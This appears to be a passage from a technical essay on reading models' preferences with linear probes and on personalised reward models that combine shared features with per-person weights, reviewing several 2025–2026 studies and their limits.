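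They also sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained on 13 and tested on the one left out. The table gives the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities. A correlation of 1 would mean that plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line.

| Model | New tasks | Topics left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that the predictions account for. For Gemma this is 75% on new tasks and 70% on new topics, and for Qwen, a larger model from Alibaba, it is 89% and 76%. The probe can't have achieved these results by memorising its training tasks. A weighted sum of activations predicts which tasks these models will choose, even on topics missing from the probe's training data.

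The probe might still be detecting something other than value. Gemma tends to choose mathematics tasks and avoid harmful requests, so a probe that detected mathematics and harm would predict many of its choices. An earlier post from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, compares three sources of features on topics left out of training.

| Source of the features | Correlation |
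|---|---|
| Gemma after training as an assistant | 0.82 |
| Gemma before that training | 0.63 |
| A small sentence embedding | 0.35 |

A commenter on the post objected that the sentence embedding model, with 22 million parameters, was too weak for a fair comparison with a 27-billion-parameter language model, and suggested Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Gilg and colleagues used that model in the later paper. The probes on both language models still beat it, and their lead widened on held-out topics. Qwen3-Embedding-8B can represent what a task is about very well, so the task's subject and wording don't fully explain the result.

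The middle row of the table is the most relevant to Kaarel's doubt. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it had been trained only to predict text, not on comparisons. A linear read-out of its activations at that stage still accounts for about 40% of the variation in the finished assistant's utilities on unfamiliar topics, compared with about 67% for the assistant's own activations. So training on text alone produces a good part of the right features, and later training adds or strengthens others. The gap between the two read-outs was largest for harmful requests, security, mathematics and coding, which developers concentrate on in later training.

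A language model's embedding is partly made from preference data, since the web is full of people saying what they like and what they regret. But nobody had to collect pairwise comparisons to get it.

### More than one direction

The weights of a probe define a direction in the space of activations, and outcomes further along it get higher scores. Gilg and colleagues claim only that such a direction exists, not that it is unique, so calling it "the model's utility axis" would overstate their claim.

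One experiment removed the probe's direction from Gemma's activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. Predictions for new tasks on familiar topics barely got worse, but predictions for topics left out of training collapsed after the first removal. Many directions can therefore predict utilities by detecting things specific to a topic, but only the original one carried over to new topics. An ordinary test on new tasks from familiar topics wouldn't have shown this difference.

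Even the original direction isn't necessary for the model's choices. When the researchers deleted it while Gemma was choosing between tasks, 98% to 99% of its usual choices stayed the same. Deleting a random direction changed more of them. The researchers suggest that the model computes its choice using many other directions, so it can choose as before without this one. A probe can therefore find a good summary of the model's preferences without finding where the model stores them, if there is such a place.

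### The same outcome in another context

A language model's activations depend on everything earlier in the prompt, so the same outcome can have different activation vectors in different prompts. A probe can therefore give it different scores, even though the probe's weights are fixed.

In the earlier post, Gemma chose different tasks after an instruction such as "You hate cheese", and the utilities fitted to its new choices had a correlation of only 0.11 with the old ones. The probe, trained without any such instruction, predicted the new utilities with a correlation of 0.63. The activations had moved along the direction given by the probe's unchanged weights.

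Gilg and colleagues also gave Gemma the persona of a man who enjoys cruelty. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, supplied an answer that complied with each request, and read the score at the end of the answer. The table shows the average score for the harmful requests minus the average for the harmless ones.

| Probe trained on | Default assistant | Evil persona |
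|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The difference changed sign only for the probe on Gemma's activations. The text embedding had received the same conversation, including the instructions, so a general representation of the text wasn't enough to reproduce the reversal. However, the difference shrank but kept its sign at the end of the user's message in Gemma and at both positions in Qwen.

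The probe also weakly predicted the evil persona's choices among ordinary tasks. Its predictions had a correlation of +0.243 with that persona's utilities, even though those utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the default assistant's. This is evidence that the two personas share some machinery, though the predictions account for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. When the researchers instead trained a cruel character into Qwen's weights, the probe for the default assistant failed on it, with a correlation of −0.10.

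A conversation can change a probe's read-out even when no one assigns the model a persona. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted probes to Gemma's activations as it processed right and wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. One probe separated true answers from false ones, and another separated ethical answers from unethical ones. In a short exchange where the user announced that it was opposite day, the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one changed sign for both probes.

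The probes might have been detecting which answer the model was expected to give, so the researchers added opposite-day examples to the truth probe's training data. This made the probe reliable on opposite day, but it still reversed during longer role-play. In one conversation, the model began describing itself as a god and praised the spiritual power of chakras. Afterwards, false answers about chakras scored higher than true ones, while scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same. When two characters argued over whether the model was conscious, the scores swung back and forth depending on who was speaking. Stories that were plainly fiction had much less effect.

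Lampinen and colleagues studied few conversations and didn't test directions for utility. But their ethics result is closely related to utility, so it is risky to fit a probe on short prompts and trust it in long ones.

A score that changes with the conversation is a problem if we use it to record what a person values, but not if we use it to predict what a model will do next, since it should then change when the model's choices do. We could keep a single utility function by treating "a task about cheese, for a model told to hate cheese" as a separate outcome. Broome handles the circular preferences between cars in the same way, and here too someone has to decide which differences in context count.

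### Objections to the elicited preferences

A model can give consistent answers without wanting anything. A person asked to pick the longer of two words would also give complete and transitive answers that a table of scores would fit perfectly. A language model could answer Mazeika and colleagues' questions by estimating how good most people would find each outcome. Larger models can estimate this more accurately, so this explanation also predicts that consistency increases with size.

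Gilg and colleagues' method is less open to this objection because the model has to do the task it chooses. They also shifted how often Gemma chose a task from about 1% to about 99% by adding the probe's direction to that task's activations and subtracting it from the other's. The same technique had almost no effect on Qwen.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), whom Gilg and colleagues cite, caution that the format used to elicit a model's preferences substantially shapes what researchers measure. A prompt that allows only "A" or "B" always produces a preference. Asking in both orders prevents a habit of answering "A" from favouring either outcome, but a model that always answers "A" for some pair will still choose each outcome half the time. The fitted scores will then treat the two outcomes as about equally good, even though the model may not have compared them.

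Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict free-form answers. For example, they asked which painting a model would save from a museum fire and checked whether it named the one with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so just over 60% of the time. This shows a connection between scores and behaviour, but a model that maximised its utility would choose the highest-scoring option every time. Some of the misses may be near-ties, which would matter little.

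Mazeika and colleagues used their logarithmic curves to calculate that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The same model may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly. They think the fitted scores reveal values that direct questions miss, but the forced choices are also answers to prompts and are not necessarily more sincere than the model's direct answers.

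The calculation can also turn a slight preference into a shocking ratio. If two countries have the same slope a and their curves differ in height by d, the exchange rate is

e^(d/a).

Suppose d is 0.23. With a slope of 0.5, one life in the favoured country is worth 1.6 in the other. With a slope of 0.1, it is worth ten. The preference between countries is equally strong in both cases, but the second model's utility rises more slowly with the number of lives. A ratio of ten could therefore come from a strong bias between nationalities, or from a weak bias combined with a utility that barely changes with the number of lives. These faults would need different corrections.

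### Accurate scores don't make parts add up

None of these probes tests whether the utility of a combination is the sum of the utilities of its parts. The model encodes the full text of each outcome as a separate vector, and the probe only has to score that vector correctly.

If a probe reads utility linearly from a model's vectors, the vectors can add only where utilities do. A pair of shoes is worth more than the left shoe's value plus the right shoe's, so if a probe correctly scores each shoe, the pair and neither, their vectors don't add. Similarly, for a probe to score one, two and three units correctly on the logarithmic curve above, the step between vectors along the probe's direction would have to be shorter from two units to three than from one to two.

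Good linear probes are thus evidence for a linear read-out, but they don't test additive composition, which Kirchner's basis also requires.

To test composition, one would fit a probe to single outcomes, collect choices that involve combinations, and check whether a combination's score differs from the one the four-cornered formula gives. The result would depend on which combinations were used, since a haircut and a mended bicycle might fit the formula even in a model that treats the shoes correctly.

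### From a model's preferences to a person's

Kirchner wanted a person's utility function, but the high correlations above are for models' utilities, which can be completely different. Gemma prefers mathematics and fiction to many other tasks, but the person using it may want a spreadsheet fixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have increasingly similar utilities, which they attribute to overlapping training data. That overlap makes the models more like each other, but not more like any particular user. Mazeika and colleagues also warn against confusing a reward model with a language model's own values.

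One can train a probe on a language model's activations to predict human choices. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, did this with Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small model that passes each token through the same layers four times. The data came from HH-RLHF, a set of Anthropic conversations in which people chose between two final replies. After training on 32,000 pairs, the probe picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 new pairs. Choosing the longer reply matched the human choice 51.8% of the time.

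An earlier version of the paper reported 95.2% accuracy for a nonlinear evaluator and 84.5% for a linear probe. Kirin has withdrawn both figures. The evaluator had learned to favour whichever reply came first, and the test always put the preferred reply first. When the order was reversed, its accuracy on the full test set fell from 94.9% to 19.2%. The linear probe's test examples were derived from its own training pairs.

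The earlier version also concluded that preference exists only in the comparison between replies, because a probe on the difference between their vectors did better than a probe on single replies. A linear probe can't show this, because its score for the difference between two vectors equals the difference between its scores for each vector. Kirin therefore trained two small nonlinear networks. One scored each reply separately and got 64.9% right, while the other read both replies together and got 65.6% right. The difference could easily be chance, so requiring a single score for each reply lowered accuracy little or not at all here. Requiring the score to be linear lowered it slightly more, by 2.3 percentage points when the linear probe and the first network had the same inputs.

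For Gemma's own choices, the earlier post reports that the probe predicted the winner in 77% of pairs. Ouro's 61.5% could be so much lower for several reasons. Ouro is a tenth of Gemma's size. Its probe compared two replies to the same conversation, which are often of similar quality, while Gemma's compared tasks as different as algebra and fraud. Human labels also contain mistakes and disagreements. If a quarter of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect probe would match only 75% of them, and a probe that matched 61.5% would choose the better reply about 73% of the time. Nobody knows what share of these labels is wrong, so we can't tell from the 61.5% how much of human preference the activations contain.

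Others have found even imperfect probes useful. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses them to extend a small set of preference labels to unlabelled data, then fine-tunes on that data.

Kirin's probe was trained on labels from many annotators, so its weights describe a group. Fitting them to one person would take a great deal of that person's time. The earlier post on Gemma used about 15 comparisons for each of 10,000 tasks, or about 75,000 in total if each comparison counts towards both of its tasks. A language model can easily answer that many, but a person answering one every four seconds, the pace Kirchner imagined, would need about 83 hours.

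## Learning the features from many people's comparisons

Kaarel's compromise was to train the embedding on other people's preferences and then fit only a few weights to the person in question. If this works, it saves most of those 83 hours, because the person no longer has to determine thousands of weights. Three groups of researchers published versions of the idea within weeks of each other in 2025. All three give person i the utility function

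uᵢ(x) = wᵢ · φ(x),

where φ(x) is a list of d features of the outcome x, and wᵢ is that person's list of d weights. Everybody shares φ, which can be any neural network.

The idea comes from recommender systems, where utilities can be arranged in a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. Each person's comparisons reveal only a little of their row. But if every row is a mixture of the same few rows, everybody's comparisons together can determine those shared rows, and a handful of comparisons from one person can determine that person's mixture. An item's features are its values in the shared rows. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoRe* that a language model has far too many possible responses to give each one a column. A network therefore has to compute a response's features from its text.

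### Shared features and personal weights

Joint training uses the same comparisons as an ordinary reward model, plus a label for who made each one. If person i made the comparison, the loss is

L = −log S(wᵢ · φ(good) − wᵢ · φ(bad)).

With P for the probability that the model gives the label, the derivatives are

∂L/∂wᵢ = −(1 − P)(φ(good) − φ(bad)) and ∂L/∂φ(good) = −(1 − P)wᵢ.

The weights move towards the features of the winner, and the features of the winner move in the direction of the weights.

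Suppose half the raters like long answers and half like short ones. A single shared scorer does best by giving long and short answers the same score, with a loss of 0.693. If φ has a feature for length, a weight of 2 for the first group and −2 for the second predicts 88% of either group's choices between answers that differ by one unit.

Training the features and the weights together is harder than training either alone, because the loss depends on their product and can have many local minima. The solution also isn't unique. Suppose a person's utility is 2 × brevity + 1 × formality. If brevity + formality replaces brevity as a feature, the same utility becomes 2 × (brevity + formality) − 1 × formality. The weight on formality has changed sign, although the person's preferences are the same. One therefore can't tell what somebody values from their weights without also looking at the other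 features.

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) stabilise training by starting from a matrix factorisation of the raw answers and penalising large weights. Their method requires several people to judge the same pairs, which few datasets offer, so they mostly used language models to simulate users.

Fitting the model to a new person is much easier because, with φ frozen, it is logistic regression on the differences between feature vectors. Every local minimum of the loss is then a global minimum. The table gives the number of parameters fitted in each step, including for the version in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025). The LoRe row is for ten features.

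| Version | Learned from the group | Learned from a new person |
|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues, 32 features | About 2 billion network weights, plus 32 per rater | 32 weights |
| LoRe, ten features | 40,960 weights on a frozen embedding, plus 10 per rater | 10 weights |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, six features | About 500 million network weights, plus 6 per rater | 6 weights |

LoRe also requires each person's weights to be nonnegative and add up to 1. Someone who dislikes long answers then can't have a negative weight on length, so φ needs a separate feature for brevity. The requirement also makes it hard to represent two people who have the same tastes but differ in how consistently they choose, because more consistent choices normally correspond to larger weights.

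### How many comparisons a new person needs

Barreto and colleagues simulated users who like or dislike each of 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. They trained a network on about 61,000 pairs of answers without specifying the properties, then tested it on 500 new users. Thirty comparisons from a new user were enough for the model to adapt well, and with ten it predicted about 70% of the user's choices.

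There are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible users, and ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so ten answers are too few to identify every user exactly. The model still does fairly well because most pairs differ in several properties at once.

The researchers also took a scorer trained on everyone's pooled answers and refitted only its last layer to each new user's ten comparisons. This did no better than the original scorer. They conclude that features learned without telling people apart can't capture the differences between them. That may be right, but it is also possible that the features do capture those differences and that ten comparisons are far too few to fit the last layer's roughly two thousand weights.

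Shenfeld and colleagues reduce the number of questions by choosing each one to be as informative as possible given the answers so far. Fifteen questions chosen this way did as well as more than forty random ones. They also recruited 28 volunteers, used 15 comparisons from each to fit that person's weights, and tested on 15 more. The volunteers preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the individual weights mattered, because answers tuned to the average volunteer might also have beaten the default.

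Accuracy on new people is a more direct test, and the results conflict. Bose and colleagues reported large gains over one shared scorer. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) reran LoRe on the same three datasets, along with their own method, VRF, in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. PersonalLLM simulates users as mixtures of ten reward models. The Reddit data are paid workers' judgements of summaries, and PRISM has ratings of chatbots by 1,500 people from 75 countries. The table gives accuracy on people left out of training.

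| Data | Comparisons per new person in the original test | Shared scorer, original | LoRe, original | Shared scorer, rerun | LoRe, rerun | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% | 60.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| PRISM | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

LoRe's ten-point lead on PRISM disappeared in the rerun. In the original test, Bose and colleagues fitted a linear layer to frozen embeddings from an existing reward model, while in the rerun Lee and colleagues trained all of a small language model. Each group was also comparing its own method with a rival's. The method of Shenfeld and colleagues did even worse in the rerun on PersonalLLM. It scored 94.4% on people from the training group but 81.1% on new people, well below the shared scorer.

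Lee and colleagues blame the practice of fitting each person's weights separately from scarce data and then treating them as certain. In VRF, a network turns each comparison into an estimate of the person's tastes, with a measure of its uncertainty. VRF combines these estimates, counting the more certain ones more heavily, and sets the person's weights by how close the result is to patterns learned from the group. A person who has answered one question therefore gets weights that resemble other people's. On PRISM, VRF's lead over the best rival was largest with a single comparison, at 1.9 points.

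So a new person needs to give between a handful and about fifty comparisons. Thirty comparisons take half an hour if each pair of answers takes a minute to read. This gives a large improvement over a shared scorer for simulated users, but I would not count on more than a point or two for real people until somebody reproduces LoRe's result on PRISM.

The group matters as well as the newcomer. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between training error and true error, whose main term grows with the square root of

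(V₁/n + V₂) / m,

where m is the number of raters, n is the number of comparisons from each, V₁ is how much the loss varies within a person and V₂ is how much it varies between people. More answers from the same raters reduce only the V₁ term. If V₁ = V₂ and there is money for 10,000 comparisons, collecting one from each of 10,000 people makes the main term about seven times smaller than collecting 100 from each of 100 people. But one comparison per person is too few for joint training, because a separate set of weights for each person could fit any single label. The practical lesson is to recruit many raters and ask each of them several questions.

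### Preferring what lies near a point

A weighted sum has no best amount of anything. If the weight on sweetness is positive, a sweeter dessert always scores higher. In the ideal-point model, which Jamieson and Nowak used to count rankings, each person instead prefers whatever lies closer to their favourite position z. Taking utility as minus the squared distance,

u(x) = −‖x − z‖² = 2z · x − ‖x‖² − ‖z‖².

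The last term is the same for every outcome, so it cancels in a comparison. The other terms form a weighted sum of the coordinates of x and one nonlinear feature, ‖x‖², whose weight is −1 for everybody. The ideal-point model is therefore a shared-feature model. For someone whose ideal sweetness is 6, desserts with sweetness 4, 6 and 9 have utilities −4, 0 and −9.

Ordinary distance treats all features as equally important and doesn't let them interact. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, give the example of a shopper who wants one material in a $50 shoe and a different one in a $200 shoe. They replace the squared distance with (x − z)ᵀM(x − z), where the matrix M can stretch and tilt the space. They estimate M and z together from one person's comparisons. In simulations with 100 items at known positions, the estimation errors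 fell quickly as the number of comparisons rose from 10 to 500.

This flexibility means each person has to answer more comparisons. With ten features, the ideal point has 10 numbers and M has another 55. Multiplied out, the utility is a weighted sum of the ten features, their squares and the products of every pair, with 65 weights. PAL, a method by Daiwei Chen and colleagues, reduces the number of comparisons each new person has to answer by learning the space from many people and placing the new person's ideal point among a few shared prototypes.

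Tests of PAL against the weighted-sum methods don't show which is better. In simulations by Shenfeld and colleagues, after each user had given 20 answers, PAL's personalised responses beat the default 61% of the time, while those from their own method beat it 85% of the time. In the rerun by Lee and colleagues, PAL was slightly ahead of LoRe on new people in PRISM, at 60.8% to 59.7%. The choice matters less when φ is a trained network, since the network can learn the squares and products if they are needed to fit the group's comparisons.

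### What people must have in common

All these methods assume that people differ only in how they weigh shared features. Specifically, they assume there is one function φ with d coordinates, shared by everyone, such that person i's utility for every outcome x is wᵢ · φ(x) plus a constant, where the weights wᵢ and the constant depend only on the person.

If d is large enough, any group's utility functions can be written as weighted sums of d shared features. For 1,000 people, each person's utility function can serve as one of 1,000 features, with everyone putting a weight of 1 on their own and 0 on the rest. Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many features the model may turn into a separate reward model for each rater. The assumption of shared features restricts what preferences a group can have only when d is small, and it helps with a new person only if their preferences fit the same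 features.

It doesn't require additive composition, since φ reads the whole outcome.

Suppose a new person refuses to fly because of the climate, and nobody in the training group minded flying. The features learned for holidays are sunshine and food. A train holiday and a plane holiday with the same sunshine and food therefore have identical feature vectors. The model predicts a 50% chance of either choice whatever the weights are, so further comparisons can't help. If the sunny places are mostly far away, the person keeps turning them down, and the fitted weight on sunshine becomes negative. The scorer will recommend a rainy town over a sunny beach an hour away by train.

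Nothing in joint training prevents this. Each comparison moves φ only in the direction of that rater's weights, so the comparisons don't train φ to represent a distinction that affects nobody's choices. The language model underneath φ certainly distinguishes trains from planes, but the reduction to six or thirty-two features can discard the difference.

Most of the experiments could not have detected the problem because they built new users from the same 13 properties, ten reward models, or list of traits as the old users. Barreto and colleagues came closer to testing for it by using existing reward models as raters and holding out one at a time. After 50 comparisons, their method matched or beat the shared scorer in most cases. But those reward models reflect the averaged opinions of large groups, which are unlikely to include an unusual value.

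Robotics researchers met this difficulty earlier, with features that engineers wrote by hand. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) describes learning extra nonlinear features from a user's comparisons along with the weights. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) argues that a robot shouldn't be confined to known features when a person's input matches none of them, and drops predefined features altogether. With either approach, the new person has to supply data about the features as well as the weights, which sharing features was supposed to avoid.

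Two people can also share all their values and still describe outcomes differently. Both might want a "quiet" holiday, but one means no nightlife and the other means no phone signal. If the descriptions they compare include nightlife and phone signal as separate features, the model can give each person different weights. But if the descriptions use only the word "quiet", both people choose the same holidays and get the same weights, and the model will be wrong about at least one of them once descriptions include those details.

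If people write their own descriptions, one person might call a village "quiet" while another calls it "dead after six". φ then gives the same village two different vectors. Each person's scores may still be right for their own wording, but we can't safely apply one person's weights to another's descriptions. Learning a separate φ for each person would fix this, but then people would have no features in common. It is simpler to give everyone the same detailed descriptions.

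### Other people's preferences in the embedding

Kaarel's dilemma was that an embedding good enough to make utility linear would already contain the preferences. In these methods, the embedding does contain preferences, but they are other people's. For PersonalLLM, LoRe used 45 comparisons from each of 1,000 simulated users, or 45,000 in total, and then nine from each new user. The 45,000 comparisons determine which features matter to people like the new user, and the nine determine how much each feature matters to that user. This resolves the dilemma for new users, provided that their values resemble the group's. But the group's preferences still have to be collected first, and Kirchner had wanted an embedding that came before any preference data.

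He does get something close to his basis, though. Let four holidays have the following sunshine and food: A is (0, 0), B is (1, 0), C is (0, 1) and D is (2, 1). Then φ(D) = 2φ(B) + φ(C) − 2φ(A), and for anyone whose utility is linear in these two features,

u(D) = 2u(B) + u(C) − 2u(A).

The coefficients are the same for everybody. With d features, scores for d + 1 suitably different outcomes fix a person's utility for all the others, so six features require seven outcomes. The formula comes entirely from φ. It doesn't mean that holiday D is made out of A, B and C, or that anyone gets several holidays at once. It gives the wrong utility for D for the person who won't fly whenever D is the only one of the four that needs a plane.
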